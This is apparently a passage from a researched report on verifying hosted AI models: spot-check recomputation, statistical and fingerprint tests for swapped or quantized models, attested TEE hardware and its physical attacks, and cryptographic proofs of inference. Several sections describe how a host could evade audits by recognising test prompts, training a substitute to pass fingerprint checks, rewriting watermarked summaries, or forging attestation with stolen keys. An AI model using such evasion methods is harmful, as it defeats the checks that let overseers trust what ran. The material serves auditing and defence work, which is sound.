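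The checker can then repeat the work on the same type of GPU. It could use a different type, but the hardware's rounding would hide some changes. When Cankaya used an H100 to check calculations from an A100, changing the number format produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the two GPUs, but changing the batch size produced none that stood out.

To check a host's work exactly without the host's hardware, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It copies details such as which digits a particular GPU drops when it adds, and uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's results for one function. The program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in one test on a small Qwen model, as well as complete runs of the model on short texts. It failed only on the H100 with texts of about 100 tokens, where it got 37.9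 percent of the values wrong in one step because the GPU used a proprietary routine. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, independently reproduced matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, from three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

Cankaya's program covers only NVIDIA GPUs and only models that use all their parameters for every token. Most leading models don't, but Cankaya expects the program to extend to them because they use the same basic operations.

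### How many requests to recheck

Suppose a host answers a million requests a day and secretly sends 1 percent of them to a cheaper model. A checker picks 300 requests at random and reruns them. Each has a 99 percent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The checker therefore has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered request. In general, if the host alters a fraction *f* of its requests and the checker reruns *k* of them:

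*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests. If the host answered ten million requests a day, 300 checks would work just as well. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of catching a host that alters one request in a thousand. For a large model and requests of typical length, the basic arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy all day. Imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many processors.

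Spot checks work much better against a host that cuts costs on all its answers than against one that tampers with a few important ones. If a host changes only ten of the million answers it gives in a day, perhaps those to one customer, 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. The checker would have to rerun more than a quarter of the day's requests for a 95 percent chance.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the host can't tell which requests the checker will pick. If it can, it will answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. Requests at temperature zero or a familiar set of test prompts could reveal an audit. It is safer to choose from ordinary requests after the host has answered them. The host must also commit to its records before it learns which requests were chosen, or it could rerun those requests properly and replace the original records.

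*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a procedure for checking a company that fine-tunes, or further trains, a customer's model. After the company seals a record of every training step, a public source of random numbers determines which steps an auditor will repeat. The company must not be able to prepare several sealed records and pick one after seeing the random numbers.

The checker also needs a complete list of requests to choose from. A host that leaves the altered ones out of its log will pass every check. Valorant's server doesn't have this problem because every player's input goes through it.

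Finally, the formula assumes that each check gives the right result. If a check wrongly fails 1 percent of honest requests, an honest host also has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one check in 300. This is a strong argument for exact comparison. The formula also doesn't fit Token-DiFR very well, because Token-DiFR may need thousands of tokens to detect a subtle change. It therefore often has to judge many answers together, and a few altered ones would have little effect on the average.

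Volunteer computing used an older form of the same idea. SETI@home, which began in 1999, had volunteers' home computers search radio telescope recordings for signs of other civilisations. Some computers returned wrong results, because they were faulty or because their owners cheated to climb the project's rankings, so the project sent each piece of work to more than one volunteer and compared the results. BOINC, the software platform that grew out of SETI@home, also had to allow for processors that round numbers differently. It can send every copy of a job to computers with the same kind of processor and operating system, so that correct results match exactly. Running every job twice doubles the computation, so BOINC can also skip the second run for computers with a good record, except in random checks. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for language models, in which other machines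 rerun a request to settle a dispute. This also requires correct runs to produce identical output, bit for bit.

### Whether a whole fleet can stay reproducible

Keeping thousands of servers reproducible for years is harder than reproducing a small model in an experiment. The hosting software, the mathematical libraries, the connections between GPUs and any code the host wrote all have to be predictable at the same time. Much of this software belongs to other companies, and any update could change the order in which numbers are added. Honest hosts would bear most of the burden, and some might move their work to machines that nobody checks.

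A host can make every machine add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the machines down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for LMSYS's own version and 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's. People often quote a slowdown of about 20 percent for the Thinking Machines Lab version, but Cooper and colleagues say that figure covers only matrix multiplication. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 model, for which it wrote its own software.

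These modes also don't always give reproducible results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the reproducible modes of two popular hosting programs, vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, three of the four set-ups gave identical results throughout. On a Gemma model, all four failed in every kind of test. One test compared writing an answer token by token with processing the finished text at once, the shortcut that lets a checker use less computation. In that test, one of the vLLM set-ups matched in only 5 of 384 cases. Qin and colleagues then built their own hosting program and proved mathematically that its results don't depend on such choices. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and it was faster than vLLM's reproducible mode but slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

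*LLM-42* (2026) proposes to save time by making only selected requests reproducible. This suits a customer who wants a repeatable answer, but it would be a poor basis for spot checks because the host would know which requests a checker could rerun exactly.

Cankaya's approach avoids most of these drawbacks because the host keeps its ordinary software and only records what it did. When that software is updated, the host adds a new entry to the record, although the checker may have to extend the imitation program to cover the update. This seems to answer the objection well for running a model. Training is harder to check because more of its software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. However, large developers already tend to avoid such software because it makes training less stable.

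It is less clear what a checker should do when a comparison fails, because the cause could be cheating, an update that somebody forgot to record, or a fault in the imitation program. If honest hosts fail often, checkers will get used to accepting excuses, and a dishonest host can offer the same ones.

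## Testing hosted models by their outputs alone

Checks that use a host's random seeds, activation fingerprints or batch sizes need the host's cooperation, and most customers get only the text of the answers. They can still send the same questions to the host and to a service they trust, then compare the results. A model's answers vary between runs, so these tests compare patterns across many answers. This resembles judging a player by how they play, but a game server receives everything the player does, while the tester sees only the answers to its own questions.

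### Developers' tests of other companies' servers

Moonshot AI built a test of this kind, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after users complained that its Kimi K2 models handled tool calls badly on some hosts. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something, such as search the web. The verifier sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests and whether each call follows the required format.

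In November 2025, Moonshot's own service called a tool on 1,958 of the requests for K2 Thinking. The match score counts both missed and extra calls against a host. When Moonshot tested its own service again, the score averaged only 76 percent, which means that two runs with 1,958 calls each would agree on about 1,490 of them. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73 percent.

Nine of the eleven outside hosts passed. Novita narrowly failed with 72 percent. Chutes scored 68 percent and called a tool on 3,657 requests, nearly twice as many as Moonshot's service. The score is a fairly blunt measure, because a host that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would still have scored about 66 percent. The share of calls with the right format ranged from 83 percent at Chutes to 100 percent at Fireworks.

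A host with the right weights can still get a bad result. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the test on a genuine copy of an earlier K2 model with the hosting program vLLM. Only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation instead of replying. vLLM also garbled empty messages and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

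Moonshot changed the template it publishes with the model, and the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service has extra software to prevent these calls, but vLLM didn't. The test therefore compares two complete services, so a host can fail it without changing the model. Moonshot also sells access to the service it uses as the standard, which gives it a commercial interest in the comparison.

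Moonshot has since released a broader test alongside K2.6. It includes reading text in images and solving long maths problems, which can expose memory faults and effects of quantization that don't show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also describes giving hosts early access to new models and helping to fix the common hosting programs, so that customers encounter fewer faults.

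MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar test for its own open models. One check is whether the model replies in a less widely used language when asked to. In January 2026, leaving out one setting for how the model picks words cut the success rate from 90 to 60 percent. The hosts MiniMax tested in December had scored between 20 and 50 percent on this check, and those it tested in February scored between 70 and 80. MiniMax had released newer models in between, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the hosts. The pass marks are also uncertain. MiniMax expects 98 percent of tool calls to have the right format, but its own service for one model reached only 95.6 percent in April.

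Independent testers have found similar differences. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a maths competition paper, the median score was 93.3 percent at the best hosts, 80 percent at Microsoft Azure and 36.7 percent at CompactifAI, whose business is compressing models. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored customers' requests for more reasoning. Within days Azure had fixed the fault and matched the best hosts, as had Groq. OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test with the model.

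### Statistical tests for a swapped model

Developers mainly test for faults. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a host that substitutes a cheaper model and tries to hide it. The host might use a quantized copy, send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise known test questions and answer them with the genuine model.

Quantized copies were very hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers distinguished 8-bit copies from the originals with only 48.7 to 51.7 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. Earlier work had used the same method to tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same family about 80 percent of the time.

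Standard exams did little better. An 8-bit copy of a large Llama model scored 77.8 percent on a general knowledge exam, compared with 78.2 for the original, and it beat the original on a set of difficult science questions. Asking each model 500 times what it was usually produced the name of its family, but almost never the correct size or level of quantization. A host can also change the name by adding an instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

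A more sensitive method compares a collection of the host's answers with a collection of the reference model's answers to the same prompts. The tester counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the host's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the reference model's, the two sources probably differ. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the two collections together, splits them again at random and repeats the measurement to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

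Cai and colleagues ran this test on 25 prompts. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time, even when the copy produced every answer. It worked better for larger models, but when the copy produced only 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. Differences in hosting software can also cause false alarms.

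Some hosts also return the probability that the model gave to each token. These probabilities are much better evidence, but a tester needs a copy of the model for comparison, and a host can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined host, and recommend protected hardware.

### Asking for random numbers

Two studies from July 2026 get more evidence from each query by asking language models to choose at random, which they do badly. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

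Bruckner put ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colours and animals, to 165 models in four languages. The method compares how often two services give each answer. The distance between them is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the services have no answers in common. The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between two different models.

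The tester has to choose a distance at which a service fails. A stricter limit catches more impostors but also rejects more genuine services. With the limit set to make these two error rates equal, both were 23.3 percent in Bruckner's tests with a single question-and-language combination, 10.6 percent with eight combinations (about 120 queries), and 7.3 percent with about 600 queries. Even the lowest rate is high for routine use. If 10 out of 100 services were impostors, the 600-query test would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag six or seven genuine ones.

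These figures also somewhat overstate how well the test would work in practice. The genuine cases compared answers that Bruckner had collected from the same model, over the same period and through the same mix of hosts. A real tester would often have to compare one host with another. When Bruckner did this, the chance of ranking a genuine service closer to the reference than an impostor fell from 97 to 88 percent. The impostors were other models in the collection, so the error rates give little indication of how well the test detects quantized copies. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning a tester can't switch off, including some flagship models.

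Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for a reseller that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Their method, IRIS, asks for short random strings and trains a classifier to spot answers that would be unusual for the genuine model. Suppose 5 percent of the genuine model's answers look unusual, and 60 percent of the cheaper model's do. A tester who sends 80 queries expects about 4 unusual answers from an honest reseller. If the reseller diverts 30 percent of requests, the expected number is about 17. If it diverts 10 percent, the number is only about 8, which is harder to distinguish from bad luck. The tester can also estimate how much the reseller is diverting:

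*share diverted = (observed rate − genuine rate) / (cheaper model's rate − genuine rate)*

Seventeen unusual answers out of 80 is about 21 percent, and the formula gives 16/55, or roughly 30 percent.

IRIS did well when the reseller diverted a lot of traffic and badly when it diverted a little. The table gives average results for 80-query audits of mixtures that the researchers made from real answers by 17 models.

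| Share of requests diverted | Audits that raised an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The table leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their random strings were too similar for an audit of this size to tell apart. Many of these pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, which are the kind of models a host might swap to save money. Some pairs also had far more false alarms than the average. For one pair, IRIS flagged honest service 56 percent of the time. A stricter calculation reduced the average false alarm rate to below 1 percent, but the rate for one pair, possibly the same one, was still 39 percent.

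IRIS also compared real hosts offering the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. This high sensitivity makes a detected difference harder to interpret. If nearly all hosts differ, a customer needs to know which differences matter before accusing anyone.

### A hidden pattern in the reasoning summary

Many models reason at length before answering, and some services show the customer only a summary of that reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SumMark, a system that puts evidence of the model's identity into this summary. The host must cooperate during setup. An auditor draws up a secret list of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. If an ordinary summary contained 30 listed words in every 100, one from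 the approved model might contain 45. Anyone with the secret key can count the listed words.

SumMark checks each summary separately, so one ordinary request can be enough for a verdict. In tests on three Qwen models and one Llama model, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, the researchers set the limit so that 1 percent of genuine summaries failed. SumMark then detected an average of 97.5 percent of substitutions on general questions and over 99.9 percent on maths and programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4 percent.

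The method was less reliable against quantization and deliberate evasion. For the smallest Qwen model, it detected an 8-bit copy only 3.6 percent of the time on programming questions. When another program rewrote the summaries, detection fell to 79 percent on average and 57 percent in the worst case. A substitute model trained to imitate approved summaries had up to 63 percent of its own summaries accepted.

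SumMark also assumes that the host can use the add-on without being able to copy it. Netrek's maintainers faced a similar problem when they hid a key in a program they gave to players. The researchers suggest that the auditor could run the add-on instead of the host, or protect it in some other way. Even then, the host could have the approved model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The researchers acknowledge that SumMark does not certify the answer.

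### Hosts that recognise a test

Like spot checks, all these tests are weaker if the host can recognise them, and the developers' tests are especially easy to recognise. Moonshot has published half of its 4,000 requests to help hosts find faults, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* makes it easy to replay the official set. The unpublished half offers limited protection, because a host receives those requests when Moonshot tests it.

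Bruckner's questions are less obvious, since a tester can reword them endlessly and mix them with ordinary requests. Bruckner left testing reworded questions for later, though, and few ordinary customers ask for a random colour, animal or city dozens of times. Bruckner also argues that a host could imitate a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions only by more or less running that model. But to pass an audit, a host needs to imitate only the answers that the audit measures. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study called GhostPrint, which found that a weaker model could learn to pass fingerprint tests.

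SumMark mostly avoids recognisable questions, because the auditor can check the summary of any customer's request. However, it works only if the host takes part.

When a service fails a well-designed test, the customer has good evidence that the service did not behave like the reference model on those questions at that time. The cause could be a cheaper model, a faulty template or an old version of vLLM. A pass is weaker evidence, because the host may have treated other requests differently or may change the model the next day.

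The outputs also show very little about what else the host's machines did. A monitor that only reads answers does not change them, so the answers from the bank's server will not show whether the nightly "no problem detected" report is true.

These weaknesses matter less when the aim is to catch a careless or greedy host. A host with a misconfigured server has no reason to try to recognise tests, and it may welcome the result, as Azure presumably did. As with spot checks, a host is also easier to catch if it cuts costs on much of its traffic. A well-made 8-bit copy could still go undetected, but a much smaller model from another family would probably be caught.

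Some sellers don't seem to take even basic precautions. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 46 percent of unofficial resellers' services failed an identity check. One service claimed to sell access to GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Checks like these can be very cheap. Bruckner collected 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35.

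## Attested hardware for AI models

The answers a host returns can't show whether a monitor was running when the model wrote them. A developer could learn more from a signed record of what the machine loaded, like the one a TPM keeps on a gaming PC. But a TPM doesn't protect that software while it runs, and the owner of a server can usually read or change anything in its memory.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives, and it detects tampering with that memory. It also signs a digest of the software it loaded at launch, called a measurement. A remote party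 can check the measurement before sending the machine anything secret.

### From the processor to the GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical server. The server's administrators can start and stop the virtual machine but are not supposed to be able to see inside it.

But language models run mostly on GPUs, and the connection between the processor and the GPU normally carries prompts, answers and weights unencrypted. NVIDIA's H100 GPU extended TEE protection across this connection. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100 still needs a server processor with its own TEE. The GPU signs a report of its state, and the two chips encrypt the data and commands they send each other.

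The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or protect the fast links that connect one GPU directly to another, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A large model that needed several H100s therefore had to send data between them through the host processor. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

### One request on a bank's server

Suppose a developer lets a bank run a closed model in the bank's building. The bank stores the encrypted weights, and the developer keeps the key on a server elsewhere. The first five steps below follow NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, and the last two follow Asad and Grunseid's account of the hardware.

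1. The bank's server starts a protected virtual machine containing the approved software. A small program inside it contacts the developer's key server and asks for the key to the weights.
2. The program collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, and sends it to the key server.
3. The key server passes the evidence to a checking service, which compares the measurements with a list of known good ones. The service can ask Intel or NVIDIA to check the evidence from their own chips.
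4. If everything matches, the key server sends back a token, which the program exchanges for the key.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.
6. A bank employee asks the model a question. The employee's computer encrypts it, and only the software in the virtual machine can decrypt it. The processor encrypts the data again to send it to the GPU, which decrypts it and computes the answer.
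7. The answer returns the same way, so the bank's administrators see only encrypted traffic.

If an administrator had replaced the approved software with a version that copies the weights to a disk, the measurement in step 3 would be different and the developer would not release the key. The administrator could still prevent the model from running. NVIDIA says its design does not cover this, nor does it cover flaws in the approved software or the security of the network outside the virtual machine. Step 6 therefore depends on the software's author having set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

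### How much the protection slows a model

Protection mostly slows communication between chips, while the GPU's calculations take about as long as before. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, sending one instruction to a single Blackwell GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In their simplified imitation of a language model, which sent about 181 instructions for each round of tokens, protection increased the time per round from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as a single bundle, protection increased the time by only 4 percent.

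The same pattern held for real models. The standard version of SGLang, a common hosting program, ran 35 to 39 percent slower on one protected GPU in its least favourable mode. Bundling instructions and making some corrections to the program reduced the loss to below 1 percent. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight, because more GPUs exchange more encrypted data. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent.

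Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells protected AI computing, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead. They publish their unfavourable results along with the favourable ones, but they measured only the overhead and assumed that the protection works.

Cai and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, measured an older H100 running a small Llama model:

| | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
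| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |
| Wait for first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

They consider the second row the most important for a host, because hosts serve many customers at once and charge by the token. An extra 11 milliseconds before the first word is unlikely to bother anyone. On these figures, the slowdown is not a strong reason to refuse the protection, at least for a host whose engineers know how to configure it.

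### Evidence of which model ran

Cai and colleagues call attested hardware the most robust solution to hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The tricks that help a host pass tests of its answers don't change the measurement that the chip signs. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

Attestation can show which model is running only if it covers the weights as well as the software. The developer of a closed model can encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved software. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but the approved software can compute a digest of the weights file and load the file only if the digest matches the expected value.

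This resembles the digest that a Slashdot reader proposed for Quake. That proposal failed because an altered client could compute the right answer from a spare copy of the genuine program. In a TEE, the chip signs a measurement of the program that computes the digest, so a host that altered this program to report the digest of a spare file would change the measurement.

Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, since a customer can't check a signature that the host doesn't provide. Customers also need to know which measurement is correct. That requires open serving software, which outsiders can build and measure, and a trustworthy way to publish the digests of the weights.

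Updates make this harder, because any change to the software changes its measurement. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) says the rules for releasing a model's key must keep working when software is updated and permissions expire. If the list of approved measurements is out of date, the key server will refuse an honest customer who has just installed a security fix. Call of Duty players had the opposite problem when manufacturers were late releasing firmware that their PCs needed to pass the game's checks.

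### Closed models in other companies' data centres

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a closed model that runs under this kind of protection on someone else's premises. In April 2025, Shirodkar announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that customers would be able to run it on NVIDIA Blackwell systems bought from Google or another supplier. By August, the product supported protected computing on both CPUs and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In an April 2026 NVIDIA article, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck adds that even the people who run the machines can't see or alter a customer's prompts.

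That month the hosting company Cirrascale began to offer Gemini from its own data centres, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Driggers of Cirrascale stressed that either Cirrascale or its customer owns the hardware: "It is completely outside of Google." The full weights are on those machines and, according to the article, are protected by confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside a TEE.

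Anthropic's Claude followed in December 2026, on machines that Amazon manages in customers' buildings. Amazon says the arrangement meets Anthropic's security requirements. It uses the latest version of Nitro, Amazon's security hardware, to keep operators away from the data on both NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's AI chips. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon says this hardware is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises.

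Amazon also uses attestation in its cloud. AWS (2025) introduced a way for customers to verify what software a rented machine is running, including machines with GPUs. Before that, customers could lock their own administrators out of a machine but could not prove they had done so. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes signed measurements for the parts of Amazon's cloud service that handle model weights. It is less clear whether Anthropic receives such measurements from machines housed at a bank. If it does, the measurements come from hardware designed by Amazon, which also manages the machines. Google's arrangement, by contrast, relies partly on evidence from NVIDIA, which does not run the machines.

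Other companies are trying to standardise key release. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. The format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it shows how the rules work but not how well the hardware enforces them (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

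These products mainly protect the weights from the customer and the prompts from everyone else. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves needs something different, and keeping the prompts secret makes that harder to provide.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. It requires physical access to the server, where the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000.

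The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from machines protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases they extracted the attestation keys, which a machine uses to sign its measurements, from fully updated machines that Intel's or AMD's checks still rated as trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false measurement that a remote server will accept.

SecurityWeek explains that the attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection, because the stolen keys let an attacker run AI software outside any TEE while appearing to run it inside one. That protection depends on a trustworthy host processor, so a false statement about the processor weakens the evidence about the whole machine.

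Two other physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap recovered an attestation key from SGX, an older Intel TEE. Battering RAM gave access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect, and defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are designed to resist. That position is reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, where an outsider would have to get past the guards and open a server unnoticed. The customer already trusts the cloud company to control who enters the building, and the TEE adds protection against software attacks and curious administrators.

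A TEE gives much weaker protection when the operator owns the machine. In the bank example, the developer uses a TEE because it does not want to rely on the bank, but the bank controls the room, the cameras and physical access to the hardware. With a stolen attestation key, someone at the bank could pass the check in step 3 using an unprotected machine, and the developer's server would send that machine the key to the weights. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than $1,000. Gamers who install memory-reading cards in their own PCs have the same advantage over an anti-cheat company.

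A developer can reduce the risk by choosing who may hold the machines and having a third party look after them, as Anthropic does with Amazon. A large bank also has contracts and a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous cheater. AWS (2026) says its security chip protects against physical attacks. The published results for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA neither confirm nor refute that claim.

Some attacks need only software, not physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists several, including CacheWarp, which broke the integrity of SEV-SNP in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights in 2024 by observing encrypted memory. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a developer can then refuse to release keys to machines that have not installed it.

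### What a valid attestation leaves open

If nobody has attacked the bank's server and every signature is genuine, the nightly message "no problem detected" is better evidence than before. If the approved software signs the message with a key that never leaves the protected memory, the developer can rule out an employee's script or an older model as its source.

The measurement identifies only the software that started. The monitor may have crashed since then or be poor at recognising fraud, or the software may record only some of the requests. The chip would sign the same measurement in each case. Somebody has to read the software's code and test it to find out what it reports.

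Some companies let outsiders inspect the software their attested servers run. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, its servers for requests too large for an iPhone to handle, it promised to publish their software for inspection. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software for its Model Vault service so that auditors can confirm that the software does not record or leak customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). An auditor could use the same method to confirm that a program does record what a developer needs to know, though customers might object to that recording.

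The operator also decides which requests reach the protected machine. A bank employee who wanted help with fraud could ask an open-weight model on a laptop instead, and the attested log would be accurate but would not include the request. The operator can also cut the connection, and the developer can't tell this from a network fault.

The protection also removes some ways to observe the model from outside. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing a GPU's work and makes fine-grained timers unreliable. NVIDIA does this on purpose because detailed timings could reveal secrets. A developer who wants activations from a protected machine therefore has to include code to collect them in the approved software.

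Attestation depends on digital signatures at almost every step, so the manufacturer must keep its signing keys secret and the chips must check signatures properly. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when they checked updates to microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions. This flaw meant an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP.

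The signature algorithms must also be sound. If a manufacturer had to replace its algorithm, it might not be able to update chips with the old one built in, in which case their owners would need new hardware.

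## Cryptographic proofs of model computation

A developer who relies on attestation has to trust a chip in a machine that the operator may own. Recomputation avoids this, but the checker needs the weights and the customer's prompts. With a cryptographic proof, the checker would need neither a trusted chip nor the weights and prompts. The operator's machine would run the model and also produce a proof, a file that anyone could test with a fairly short calculation. If the test passed, the checker would know that the operator had done the computation correctly and would not have to repeat it.

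The operator or developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short code, like those proposed for OpenConflict, that hides the weights but would not match any others. The operator then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights, applied to a certain input, give a certain output. The proof convinces a checker that this is true and reveals nothing else about the weights.

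### Proving one multiplication

Most of the work in a network layer is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Suppose a layer has a single weight, 3, and receives the input 5, so its output is 15. The host wants to prove that it multiplied correctly without revealing any of the three numbers. After every calculation with powers, both sides divide by 47 and keep the remainder.

1. The host commits to the weight by raising 4 to the power of 3. This gives 64, which leaves 17. The host publishes the 17 before it serves anyone.
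2. A request reaches the layer as the number 5. The host computes 15 and commits to both numbers in the same way, which gives 37 for the input and 34 for the output. If the multiplication is right, the same hidden power turns 4 into 37 and 17 into 34, because raising 4 to the power of 3 and then to the power of 5 is the same as raising it to the power of 15.
3. To prove this, the host picks a random number, 9, and raises 4 and 17 to that power. It sends the results, 25 and 21. The checker replies with its own random number, 2, and the host sends back 9 + 2 × 5 = 19.
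4. The checker tests whether *4^19* equals *25 × 37^2*, and whether *17^19* equals *21 × 34^2*. Both sides of the first equation leave 9, and both sides of the second leave 24, so the checker accepts.

The checker cannot work out the input from the 19, because a host with an input of 6 and a random number of 7 would also have sent 19. If the host had committed to a wrong output, it could have passed only by guessing the checker's random number in advance, a 1 in 23 chance with numbers this small.

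Real systems use far larger numbers and add randomness to each commitment, so that the checker can't find the secret by trying every possibility. They also combine a huge number of multiplications into a few tests. The host usually computes the checker's "random" number from a digest of everything the host has sent so far, so it can produce the whole proof alone.

### NanoZK's proofs for each layer

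*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time. Each proof shows that the layer's weights match the published commitment and that its output follows from its input. The commitment to one layer's output is also the commitment to the next layer's input, so the proofs form a chain from the prompt to the answer. The host can produce the proofs in parallel. An auditor can check them without seeing the prompt, although the host still sees it.

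Some steps in a layer, such as turning scores into probabilities, use functions that are hard to express as multiplication and addition. NanoZK approximates these functions with lookup tables of 65,536 entries. Wang found that these approximations caused no measurable change in the models' accuracy at predicting text.

Wang timed the proofs on one ordinary server processor. The width in the table is the number of activations a layer outputs for each token, and attention is the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens.

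| Width | Proving attention | Checking attention | Proving a whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.9 s | 0.01 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 22 s | 0.4 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 93 s | 1.7 s | 94 s |
| 256 | 184 s | 3.4 s | ran out of memory |

Wang projects that even for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, a GPU would take 14 minutes to prove the whole model, or about 68 seconds for each of its 12 layers. Wang has not measured this, but did measure proving the part of a layer other than attention at GPT-2 Small's width of 768. This took about 26 times as long as the ordinary calculation.

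Checking a proof for all of GPT-2 would take about six minutes on a single processor thread, by the same projection. That is much longer than running GPT-2, so at this size the proof is useful only to someone who can't have the weights or the prompt.

### The largest models proved

As of late 2026, Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model whose computation has been cryptographically proved. It is an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which it uses for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that produced the proof. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside academics and the company StarkWare.

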